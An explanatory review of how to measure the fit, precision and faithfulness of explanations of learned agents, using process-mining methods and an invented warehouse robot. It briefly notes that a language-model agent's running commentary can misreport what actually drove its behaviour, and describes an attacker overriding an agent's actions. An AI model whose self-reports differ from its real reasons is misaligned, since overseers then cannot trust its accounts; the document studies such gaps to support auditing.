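# Measuring the faithfulness and simplicity of explanations of a learned agent's behaviour

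## Agents, their recorded behaviour and candidate explanations

A learned agent is a system that acquired its behaviour through training, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model that uses tools. An explanation of its behaviour is an account of how it decides what to do, in terms a person can follow. Most learned agents compute their actions in large neural networks, which nobody can read as a list of reasons, so researchers in explainable AI build separate accounts, such as a set of rules, a flow chart, a goal or a paragraph of text. Several accounts usually fit the same agent, and choosing between them requires a way to score them, but explainable AI has no standard one. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) found neither an agreed definition of explainability for agents nor standard criteria for evaluating it.

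Scoring is a more established practice in the neighbouring field of process mining. Practitioners use recorded events to build models of a process, such as the handling of a loan application, and then measure each model against the record. An agent's behaviour can also be recorded, so the same measures apply with some adjustments.

### Agents, traces and logs

An agent repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which is usually stored in a neural network. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of policy in agents that learn from rewards. A deterministic policy, π(s) = a, assigns one action a to each state s. A stochastic policy, π(a|s), assigns a probability to every action, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. Even the best explanation that names a single action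 per state will then miss some of what the agent did.

A trace is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run of an agent. For agents built on language models, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write a run in *From Features to Actions* as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T). Each step has the agent's internal state, its action (such as a call to a search tool) and the observation it receives. They judge success and failure over the whole run because an error in one step can compound in later steps.

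A log is the collection of traces used to score an explanation. Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2021), in *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data*, define it as a multiset, so a trace that occurred twenty times counts twenty times.

Researchers must decide how much detail a trace keeps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces every message in a language-model agent's run to one symbol, for instance the name of the tool that the agent called. A run becomes a sequence such as "user, search, edit, search, execute", and each of the paper's twelve public datasets uses between 6 and 42 distinct symbols. This removes the content of each search, so the trace cannot support an explanation that depends on what the agent searched for. A log also records only what the agent did, not what it would not do. The paper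 cites Gold's 1967 result that positive examples alone, however many there are, are in general not enough to identify the automaton that generated them.

### The forms an explanation takes

A candidate explanation is any account of the agent's behaviour that is specific enough to allow some actions and rule out others, or to predict the agent's actions. The common forms of explanation commit the person giving them to different claims.

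| Form | The claim it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Rules or decision tree | In a situation that meets these conditions, the agent takes this action. |
| Automaton or process model | After these steps, only these next steps can follow. |
| Graph of situations | From this kind of situation the agent takes this action and reaches that kind, with these probabilities. |
| Goal | The agent takes the actions that bring this outcome about. |
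| Feature attribution | These parts of the input influenced the action by these amounts. |
| Text | Any of the above, or a mixture, in ordinary sentences. |

Saulières reviewed over 250 papers and counted 88 works that put the policy into a readable form. In 54 of them, the agent learns such a policy from the start. The other 34 train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent and is offered as an explanation of it. Half of these surrogates are decision trees. Attribution is also popular, with 32 works drawing saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced the agent's choice of action.

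Several of these forms depend partly on a person's choices. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph of situations, using predicates a person picks to describe them, and counts how often the agent moved from one description to another. The user then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup in a cooking task, and the method computes from the graph how far the agent seems to intend it at each moment. The proposed desire is a guess about the agent's goal, which the recorded behaviour may or may not support.

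Feature attribution barely meets the definition of a candidate explanation, because somebody has to turn its numbers into a prediction before any score applies. For example, a large number on a battery reading doesn't show whether the agent will charge or carry on. Text can be just as imprecise. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) makes it more precise by splitting the user's goal into small requirements. For each one, it records whether the agent acted as though it had met the requirement and whether anything in the trace supports that, with a pointer to the step. A language-model agent's running commentary is also text, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it is a self-report, which can differ from what drove the behaviour.

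### An invented example: the warehouse robot

An invented warehouse robot makes the measures easier to compare. It has three actions: pick up, deliver and charge. Its log has 100 decisions.

| Battery | Hands | Decisions | What the invented robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Empty | 40 | Picked up 40 times |
| High | Carrying | 40 | Delivered 40 times |
| Low | Empty | 15 | Charged 15 times |
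| Low | Carrying | 5 | Charged 4 times, delivered once |

The charging dock has a lamp, and throughout the log the lamp was lit exactly when the battery was low. Five people each offer a different explanation.

| Candidate | Explanation of the invented robot | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It does one of its three actions." | 1 rule |
| B | A list of the 100 recorded moments, with exact sensor readings and the action taken | 100 entries |
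| C | "It picks up when empty-handed and delivers when carrying." | 2 rules |
| D | "It charges when the battery is low, otherwise as C." | 3 rules |
| E | "It charges when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C." | 3 rules |

A only technically qualifies as a candidate explanation, because all it excludes is a fourth action that the robot does not have. Explanations like A do occur in practice, though. Cho and colleagues report that standard process-mining tools, run on the logs of language-model agents, produce low-precision "flower models", which, like A, permit every action at every step.

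### What the model permits, what the log holds and what the system can do

Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013), in *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, drew the scoring problem as three overlapping circles. M is the behaviour that the model permits, and the model here is the candidate explanation. L is the behaviour in the log. S is everything the system can do, recorded or not. Any two of the circles give two fractions. Precision is the share of one circle that lies inside the other, and recall is the share of the other that it covers. With # for the number of behaviours in a set, the six fractions are:

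| Pair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model and log | #(L∩M) / #M | #(L∩M) / #L |
| Log and system | #(L∩S) / #L | #(L∩S) / #S |
| Model and system | #(M∩S) / #M | #(M∩S) / #S |

If all six equal one, the circles coincide, and the model describes the system exactly.

Only the top row uses quantities that an analyst has. The other four fractions contain S, which nobody can write down. It is typically infinite, and Buijs and colleagues add that any real system may do something unforeseen or change over time. The two log-system fractions measure how much of the log is noise and how complete it is. They cannot favour one explanation over another, because L and S stay the same whichever model is under test. The fractions an analyst most wants are the two for model and system, but Buijs and colleagues say that nobody can compute or even estimate them without further assumptions. The usual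 assumption, often unstated, is that the model permits nothing beyond what the system can do. This sets model-system precision to one and leaves only recall to estimate, but it seems a lot to assume of an explanation like A.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues give an example in which letters stand for actions and a log contains 66 traces of six different kinds. They drop the rarest third of the kinds, link each remaining action to those that directly followed it, and get a model that fits 60 of the 66 traces. They then compare the log and the model with a system they suppose to be behind the log. The trace *adeef* occurred ten times and the model permits it, but the system does not generate it; perhaps the recording was faulty. The model excludes *abbbcf*, which occurred five times and which the system does generate. The system can also produce *abbcf*, which is in neither the log nor the model.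 Someone with only the log would have reason to trust *adeef* more than *abbbcf* because it occurred more often, even though only *abbbcf* is a trace the system can generate.

Statistics can give some idea of how many kinds of action a record has missed. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. A sample with many species seen only once probably lacks others altogether. If f₁ species appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is the number observed plus f₁²/(2f₂). In the paper's example, the recorded actions are A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Of these five kinds of action, two appear once and two appear twice, so the estimated total is 5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 6, and the record is about 83% complete. The method assumes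 that the number of kinds is finite and that each would appear again if recording continued forever. A logging error that never recurs violates this assumption.

A learned agent is in one way easier to study than a loan department, because whoever holds the policy can run it again or place it in situations they choose, and so sample parts of S that the log does not cover. An outside auditor often cannot do this, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed their method for that case, assuming no access to the agent's program or rewards.

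### Four measures

Process miners score a model, here the explanation, on four measures. Fit is the share of the recorded behaviour that the explanation reproduces. Process miners call this replay fitness, and many explainable AI researchers call it fidelity. Precision is how well the explanation excludes behaviour the agent does not show. Generalisation is how well the explanation holds for behaviour outside the log it was built from. Simplicity is how small or easy to use the explanation is, by some stated measure. It is the only one of the four that an analyst can judge from the explanation alone.

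Fit and precision are not sufficient. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a model that scores perfectly on both but only restates the raw data in another notation. Candidate B for the invented robot is a model of this type. Fit alone is an even weaker test, but some studies use only that. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) presents process models as explanations of an agent that plays a small form of checkers. It evaluates them only on replay fitness and lists this among its limitations. Its simple models were easy to read but could not cover all of the agent's decisions.

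According to *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019), process miners agree on what recall (that is, fit) and precision should measure but disagree about generalisation. This is roughly what we would expect from the three circles, since generalisation is the measure that depends on S.

Explainable AI also has its own reason to measure fit. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) takes simplicity and broadness from work in cognitive science and epistemology on what makes an explanation good. That work leaves out correctness because it assumes the explanations are true, but a surrogate is an approximation, so its correctness can't be assumed.

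### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

All four measures leave out the agent's reasons. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation gives the reasons the agent's behaviour depends on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it may be worse than no account.

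Jacovi and Goldberg also imagined a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use this system would do better at their task because the more sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness.

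Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because people want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct. Pinto and Paquette (2024) give plausibility a larger role in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, holding that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible. They also observe that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model. That observation counts against their own plausibility requirement, because someone looking for faults wants exactly that kind of explanation and has to be able to understand it.

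A surrogate can agree with an agent in behaviour, by picking the same actions, without agreeing in reasons, which requires picking them on the same grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to infer that an explanation has not captured the agent's reasoning if it leads to different decisions. Inferring the same reasoning from the same decisions is doubtful, as D and E already suggest, since they give the invented robot the same action at every recorded moment on different grounds. A real case from Cho and colleagues also suggests this. They built one automaton from the traces of four different language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it replayed each model's runs perfectly. They infer that the surrounding tools and prompts shape the sequence of steps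 more than the model does. If so, the automaton has perfect fit for all four models but gives no way to tell their reasons apart.

The literature does not settle what "faithful" means. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) treats "fidelity and faithfulness" together, as closeness to the agent's true policy or behaviour. Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful when the trace supports its statements, regardless of the agent's inner workings. Other researchers mean faithfulness to the agent's real reasons, which nobody observes directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the tests in use as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

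## Fit: how much of the behaviour an explanation reproduces

To measure fit for the invented warehouse robot, an analyst can count how many of the 100 logged decisions each candidate explanation reproduces.

| Candidate | Decisions reproduced (invented robot) | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A: any of the three actions | 100 | 1.00 |
| B: the list of recorded moments | 100 | 1.00 |
| C: pick up or deliver | 81 | 0.81 |
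| D: charge when the battery is low, otherwise as C | 99 | 0.99 |
| E: charge when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C | 99 | 0.99 |

C misses the 19 decisions to charge. D and E miss the single delivery on a low battery. No rule that uses only the battery and the hands, and gives one action for each situation, can score above 0.99 here, because the invented robot took two different actions in the same situation.

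A scores 1.00 because it permits whatever the robot did. If A had to predict each action and guessed at random among those it permits, it would be right about a third of the time. Process miners usually test whether a model permits the recorded behaviour, while researchers who build surrogates usually test whether the surrogate predicts it. The second test is much harder to pass, so a fit of 1.00 means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

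### Matching a trace to a process model

A process model describes whole sequences, which makes it awkward to score step by step. After the first mismatch it is unclear which point in the model the agent has reached. Buijs and colleagues deal with this by alignment. Their method pairs as many recorded steps as possible with steps in some permitted run of the model. It charges a penalty for each recorded step that it has to skip and for each model step that it has to insert, and it looks for the cheapest pairing. It then divides by the worst case, in which nothing matches:

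replay fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment) / (cost when no step matches)

Suppose someone turns candidate C into a process model, "pick up, then deliver, one or more times", and the invented robot's trace is *pick up, deliver, charge, pick up, deliver*. The alignment with the lowest penalty matches four steps and skips *charge*, for a penalty of 1. If no steps matched, the method would skip all five recorded steps and insert the two steps of the model's shortest run, for a penalty of 7. Replay fitness is therefore 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A measure that accepts or rejects whole traces would give this trace 0. Analysts use both kinds of measure, and can also raise the penalty for steps that matter more, so two published fitness scores may not be comparable.

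Buijs and colleagues hold that the other three measures only make sense once fitness is acceptable. A precise and simple account explains little if it describes things the agent doesn't do. But some work measures only fitness. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) studied agents that play checkers with three pieces a side and choose moves by simulating many continuations of the game. They varied the number and length of the simulations and the depth of an exhaustive look-ahead inside each one. In each setting, the red and the white agent played 100 games. They recorded each game as a trace, with each step giving the opponent's last move, the agent's own move and the points it gained.

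Three discovery algorithms then built process models from these logs, to be used as the basis for explanations in words. The software, ProM, could not compute fitness for the models from one algorithm, iDHM, which left 36 models. All 18 from the Inductive Miner had a fitness of 1.00. Of the 18 from the Alpha Miner, nine scored 1.00 and nine scored between 0.09 and 0.21.

The Alpha Miner's scores probably have little to do with how the agents play. One setting (3,000 simulations, length 30, look-ahead 3) occurs in all three of the paper's trials. In that setting, the Alpha Miner's model scored 0.15, 0.12 and 1.00 for the red agent, and 0.12, 1.00 and 0.21 for the white agent. Since the agents' settings were the same each time, the variation must come from chance differences between the logs and from how the algorithm processes them.

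*M2-PALE* defines all four quality measures but reports only fitness, in three variants, along with computing time and memory. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation and attribute it to technical constraints in ProM, although Buijs and colleagues had already computed all four in ProM for models of a different form. Without a precision score, readers cannot tell whether the Inductive Miner's 18 models with perfect fitness describe checkers strategy or come close to flower models, which would also score 1.00. The models the paper discusses in detail come from a simplified log of ten events, so the perfect scores belong to larger models than the ones shown.

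### Agreement on single actions

For a surrogate that names one action per situation, fit is simpler to compute. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use the common definition, where π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the surrogate and S is a set of recorded situations:

agreement = (number of situations s in S where π̂(s) = π(s)) / |S|

Calculating fit requires only pairs of situations and actions, not access to the policy. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) uses such pairs from simulated creatures controlled by neural networks. It searches short symbolic programs for the one that matches the largest share of a creature's recorded actions.

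A surrogate can easily reach high agreement when the agent mostly repeats one action. One of the *ReShap* agents, trained to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, took the same action throughout its recorded games, and every surrogate matched it. *ReShap* rightly sets that result aside. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. If an agent takes one action 90% of the time, a surrogate that always predicts that action gets 90% agreement.

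Scoring each action separately helps with this. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse, then used a program to find the shortest set of logical rules consistent with the agents' traces. A typical rule is that the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Their main score, the activation rate, measures how often the rules lead to a given action when the agent chose that action.

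During training, the activation rate of the full rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30%. Veronese and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the explanations became more accurate, but the final rate is still low. It is also hard to interpret, because they define it as a sum over actions, which can exceed 100%. The rates for individual actions are more useful. The rate for loading a shelf rose a great deal, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. They suggest that movements are harder to capture because they can replace one another (three left turns make a right turn), whereas only loading picks up a shelf. When they tested the same rules in larger warehouses, the rates fell, though the rate for loading fell least.

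The activation rate has the same limitation as replay fitness. It divides by the number of times the agent took the action, so it leaves out the moments when the rules recommend loading but the agent does something else. A rule set that recommended every action in every situation would get a perfect score. The paper's second measure, feature coverage, is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature, such as the position of a requested shelf. It is calculated from the rules alone, so it doesn't measure how well they match the agent's behaviour.

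Some agents choose a number, such as how much force to apply to a joint, instead of picking from a list. An explanation can't be expected to match that number exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the turning forces chosen by an agent with those chosen by a decision tree limited to a few fixed levels. It reports the mean squared error and R², the share of the variation in the agent's choices that the tree accounts for.

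The same approach works for an explanation that predicts consequences. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) summarise an agent's behaviour as a graph of situations and label each one with estimates of the reward still to come and the risk of breaking a safety constraint. They tested the graphs on about 2,000 steps of a navigation task, averaging over five graphs per agent. The graph predicted 63.4% of actions when the agent was not under attack. When an attacker overrode the agent's choices in high-risk situations, at a 50% attack rate, agreement fell to 42.8%. The explanation was therefore less reliable under attack, when an operator would most need it. Shefin and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent behaving less consistently under attack.

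Three further agents had safety mechanisms, and the graphs predicted only 32% to 34% of their actions. The error in estimated risk was 33.2% of the scale of the values for one of the five agents and 43.1% to 62.8% for the other four, although Shefin and colleagues say in their introduction that it stays below 33.5%. Even so, participants in their user study answered 81.1% of questions correctly about the agent with the 33.2% error, using a graph that matched about a third of its actions. The questions were about its likely action in a risky state, its motive and whether it would succeed, so people can apparently understand an agent's general behaviour from a graph that gets most of its individual actions wrong.

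### Comparing rewards instead of actions

Many studies of surrogates compare rewards as well as actions, or instead of them. They let the surrogate do the task itself and compute the return gap, which is the difference between the total reward the agent earns and the total the surrogate earns. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove an exact relation between this gap and the surrogate's individual choices. Let V(s) be the reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards if it carries on as usual. Let Q(s, a) be the reward it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the price of one deviation. Leaving out the time index, their result is:

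return of agent − return of surrogate = expected sum, over the situations s that the surrogate reaches, of V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))

The proof uses the fact that each Q is the reward of the current step plus the expected V of the next situation. So in the sum, every V after the first cancels the expected V in the Q before it. This leaves the agent's expected return from the start minus the rewards that the surrogate collected.

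The formula also shows why equal reward does not mean equal behaviour. A deviation that does not change the reward adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens. If the agent is not very good, some deviations improve on its choices and cancel out others that reduce the reward.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example with two surrogates, where the one that matches the agent's actions much more often earns much less reward. The agent starts in the middle of a row of positions. Its best plan is to walk left almost to the end and then step down to a prize worth T. A surrogate that always goes left copies the agent everywhere except at the turn, and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with the agent at every position but the last, where it finds a different prize worth only slightly less than T.

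Experiments with trained agents give similar results. In *ReShap*, two surrogates imitated the same agent on a spacecraft-landing task. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of situations and earned 45.6% of its reward, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. An earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), reports one surrogate with 82.9% agreement and poor reward, and another with 54.7% agreement that did better than the agent it imitated. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also found a tree that far outperformed its original at landing, and suggests that the original had overfitted.

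Qian and colleagues conclude from the *ReShap* results that reward should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible if the aim is to replace the agent with something readable, but agreement seems the better primary measure for explaining the agent. A surrogate that earns twice the agent's reward doesn't reproduce whatever makes the agent land badly, which is probably what the person asking for an explanation wanted to know.

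An explanation can earn the same perfect score as the agent and still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a simplified version of Pong and extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from it. Both earned the maximum reward of 250, averaged over 50 games. A program that checks all possible starting positions found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, though the authors could not rule out that it fails from others.

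Veronese and colleagues compared rule sets extracted at different stages of training. They defined syntactic distance as one minus the share of rules that two sets have in common, and semantic distance as one minus the share of recommended actions that the two sets have in common in the same situation. Both distances kept changing after the agents' reward had levelled off, which they took as a sign that the policies were still changing. This is plausible, but rules that capture so little of the behaviour could also change even if the policies did not.

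Some methods use both agreement and reward. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes one, NDPS, which generates programs that mimic a network, picks the one that earns the most reward, and then improves it using a mixture of the two criteria. Another, PROPEL, also constrains the network during training so that it stays close to what a program can express. High agreement is then partly a result of the constraint, so the program may explain that network well but is no guide to a network trained without it.

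### Which situations count

Every score in this section is an average over a set of situations, usually those the agent met in its own runs. Candidate C scores 0.81 on the invented robot's log, but a robot that followed C would never charge and would soon be standing in an aisle with a flat battery. That situation never occurs in the log, so the score does not measure how well C matches the robot's behaviour there.

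Surrogates for real agents fail in the same way. A small error takes the surrogate to a situation slightly different from any the agent visited, where it has no examples and is more likely to make another error. *ReShap* includes a linear surrogate of a different agent in the landing task. The surrogate's errors built up until the lander crashed, and its return was −258.1% of the agent's. All the surrogates in that paper learned only from situations the agent had visited, a choice *ReShap* defends as keeping the surrogate close to the agent's actual behaviour.

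The standard cure is older. An algorithm called DAGGER, from 2011, collects data repeatedly, and Bastani and colleagues adapted it for decision trees in a method called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Run the original agent, record the situations it meets and the actions it takes, and train a tree on them.
2. Let the tree act, and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the original agent what it would have done in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
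4. Train a new tree on all the data so far, go back to step 2, and at the end keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to critical situations. The weight of a situation is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) of any action, which is the largest loss in value that a single wrong action could cause there. On the full game of Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds with ten traces each to produce a tree that matched the original network's perfect score of 21. The tree had 769 nodes, while DAGGER without the weights needed 7,967 for the same score.

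Step 3 needs access to the agent, which an outside auditor often lacks. More data also does not help if no tree of a reasonable size can express the policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this objection to VIPER and its successors, arguing that they produce poor trees when the original agent is hard to approximate with a tree.

A held-out test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning, only partly solves the problem. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains trees on 100,000 situation-action pairs from 1,000 runs and measures agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs. This detects a tree that has only memorised its training data, as candidate B has. But if the held-out pairs also come from the agent's own runs, they omit the situations that only the tree would get into.

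The right set of situations depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to replace the agent with the surrogate needs to know how well the surrogate does in the situations it will reach by itself. Someone who only wants to understand the agent can reasonably start with the situations the agent reaches, but should then add any they are worried about, since the agent may have met few or none of them.

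### What an average hides

Fit normally counts every decision equally, and most decisions are routine. Candidate C gets only one of the invented robot's 20 low-battery decisions right, but it scores 0.81 overall because the other 80 decisions, all made at high battery, are easy. If the log had held 1,980 high-battery decisions instead of 80, C would have scored 0.99, the same as D does now, without being any better at explaining when the robot charges.

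The *xSRL* results show something similar. Two of the agents have one policy for the task and another for safety, and the graph also has to identify which policy made each decision. For one agent it was right 94.7% of the time, the best figure in the study. Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy had taken most of that agent's actions, so a graph that always named the task policy would also have done well. The interesting cases, the safety interventions, contribute very little to the average.

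An analyst can report fit separately for each kind of situation, or give more weight to the decisions that matter, as VIPER does in training. Weighting requires a way to tell which decisions matter. VIPER uses the original agent's own estimates of reward, so its weights could be wrong in exactly the situations the agent has misjudged.

None of this changes the score of candidate A, which is 1.00 under any weighting. A ranks above D, even though a reader would at least learn from D when the invented robot charges.

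## Precision: how much an explanation rules out

Candidate A has perfect fit, but nobody can use it to predict the hypothetical warehouse robot's next action or to notice that the robot has started to behave oddly. An explanation is informative only if it rules out something the agent could have done, so analysts measure precision as well as fit.

The simplest method measures precision as the share of permitted traces that occur in the log. This fails when the explanation contains a loop. "Pick up, then deliver, one or more times" permits infinitely many traces, and a log holds finitely many, so the share is zero. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017) call the method unusable in practice for this reason in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*. According to Buijs and colleagues, analysts can only estimate precision when there are loops.

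### Counting the options an agent never uses

The best-known estimate looks at single steps instead of whole traces. An escaping edge is an option that the model permits at some point but that the log never shows there. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replay the log on the model and count the visits to each state.
2. For each visited state, count the options the model permits and the options the log uses.
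3. Divide the number of unused options by the number of permitted ones.
4. Average these shares, weighting each state by its visits, and subtract the result from 1.

For the invented robot, the four combinations of battery and hands can serve as states. A permits three actions in each state. In three of the states, which cover 95 decisions, the robot took only one action per state, so two thirds of A's options went unused. In the fourth, with a low battery and a load, it took two different actions over five decisions, so one third went unused.

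precision of A = 1 − (95 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.35

| Candidate (invented robot) | Fit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A: any of the three actions | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| B: the list of recorded moments | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: pick up or deliver | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| D: charge when the battery is low, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| E: charge when the lamp is lit, otherwise as C | 0.99 | 1.00 |

C loses 0.15 because it permits picking up in 15 moments where the robot always charged. It loses nothing for the five moments with a low battery and a load, because the robot delivered in one of them and an option counts as used if the robot takes it once.

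This is a simplified form of the published measure. Buijs and colleagues take the states from the process model and align the log with the model first, ignoring any recorded step that the model cannot match. If C were written as a process model, it would have no match for the charges, so the alignment would discard them. The remaining steps would use every option C permits, which would help its precision score, and the fault would show only in its fit.

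### Flower models from real agents

Cho and colleagues measured the precision of the flower models that standard process-mining algorithms produce. The Inductive Miner's models replayed nearly everything but had a mean precision of 0.25. The Heuristic Miner's models had fitness between 0.95 and 1.00 and a mean precision of 0.45. The paper gives these means for twelve datasets, but its table lists ten, which average 0.24 and 0.42. The highest precision, 0.80, came from the Heuristic Miner on a telecom customer-service benchmark, which has the most constrained workflow.

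Models like these tend towards flower models because an algorithm designed to fit every trace has to permit every order that appears in the traces. A coding agent may search before editing in one run, edit before searching in the next, and alternate between the two in a third. Each new order adds to what the model permits, and later traces never narrow it. When the Inductive Miner cannot sort a group of actions into sequences, choices, parallel branches or ordinary loops, it uses a loop that permits them in any order.

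The invented robot would cause the same problem if its log held only action names. A charge can follow a pick-up or a delivery, and either can follow a charge. The only orders missing are two pick-ups in a row and two deliveries in a row. The resulting model would be close to a flower model, although the robot's behaviour is almost perfectly regular when its battery level is taken into account.

Cho and colleagues define precision differently for their own automaton, as the share of invalid traces it rejects. They made invalid traces by drawing actions at random and shuffling real traces. On eight datasets, the automaton rejected all the random traces and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones.

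This test is much easier to pass than it looks, because one forbidden step is enough to reject a whole trace. Suppose a model allows half of all possible pairs of consecutive actions. A random trace of 20 actions contains 19 such pairs, so the model accepts it with probability (1/2)¹⁹, about one in 500,000. The model therefore rejects almost every random trace, even though it allows half of the actions at each step. The paper reports its rejection rates next to the miners' precision scores, but these are different quantities and cannot be compared.

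A harder test in the same paper makes one small change to a real trace. Depending on the dataset, the automaton rejected 77% to 100% of traces in which one action had been swapped for another valid one, and 61% to 98% of traces with one action missing. Auditors often care about missing steps, for instance when an agent issues a refund without checking the customer's identity. The automaton checks only neighbouring pairs of actions, so a trace built to preserve the usual pairs can pass, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

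### Whether precision measures behave sensibly

Tax and colleagues set out five requirements that any precision measure should meet and looked for cases where existing measures failed them. None of the measures met all five.

| Requirement | Measures that Tax and colleagues list as breaking it |
|---|---|
| The same log and model always give the same score | Simple and advanced behavioural appropriateness, escaping edges, negative events |
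| Permitting more unseen behaviour never raises the score | Escaping edges, negative events, projected precision |
| A model that forbids something scores higher than a flower model | Advanced behavioural appropriateness |
| Two models that permit the same behaviour get the same score | Simple behavioural appropriateness, escaping edges |
| Adding traces that the model permits to the log never lowers the score | Escaping edges, projected precision |

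Simple behavioural appropriateness averages the number of options open during replay, and the advanced version compares which actions sometimes follow or precede each other in the log and in the model. The negative-event measure uses actions that, as inferred from the log, could not have happened at each step. Projected precision compares the log and the model on small subsets of the actions. The version of escaping edges in the table uses an arbitrary optimal alignment when there are several, so its score can depend on which one is used.

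One of the counterexamples uses a log with a single trace, *abc*. A flower model over the three actions scores 0.33. The same model redrawn with silent routing steps scores 0.52, because the silent steps create extra states. A stricter model, in which every trace must start with *a*, scores 0.44. The redrawn flower model therefore scores higher than a model that rules something out, which also seems to break the third requirement, though the paper does not list this violation. Redrawing alone raises the flower model's score by 0.19, about as much as the gap between the two miners' means in Cho and colleagues' comparison.

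In 2018 van der Aalst, one of Tax's co-authors, extended the list to 21 propositions about fit, precision and generalisation. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* tests eleven precision measures on the eight propositions that apply to them, and marks five of these as widely accepted and three as debatable. One debatable proposition would give perfect precision to any model whose permitted traces all occur in the log, even if the model covers one trace in a thousand. Process miners also disagree about how to measure precision when the log contains behaviour that the model forbids, so Tax and colleagues left that case out of their requirements. It is the normal case for explanations of agents, including C, D and E.

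Only one of the eleven measures satisfied all eight propositions. It comes from Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2018), in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*, and it deals with infinite sets of traces by measuring how fast the number of permitted traces grows as they get longer. The method draws the model as an automaton, links every end state back to the start, and takes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which states connect. It then does the same for the traces that model and log share:

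precision = (eigenvalue for the shared traces) / (eigenvalue for the model)

In the paper's example, a login process, this gives 1.128 / 2.521, or about 0.45. Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove that if a model already fits the log, permitting more unseen traces always lowers the score. They found that each of nine rival measures violates this kind of consistency at least once. In one test, the log contained up to two repetitions of an action, and the models permitted increasingly more. Several measures gave the same score whether a model allowed up to three repetitions or up to twenty.

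The proof guarantees the order of the scores, so someone choosing between explanations could use them to rank the candidates, but would struggle to say whether a score such as 0.004 is bad. On ten of fifteen real business logs, the score was 0.004 or 0.005. The eigenvalue for the shared traces was always between 1.3 and 1.9, while the models' eigenvalues ranged from about 2 to 390, so the score depended almost entirely on how many choices the model left open.

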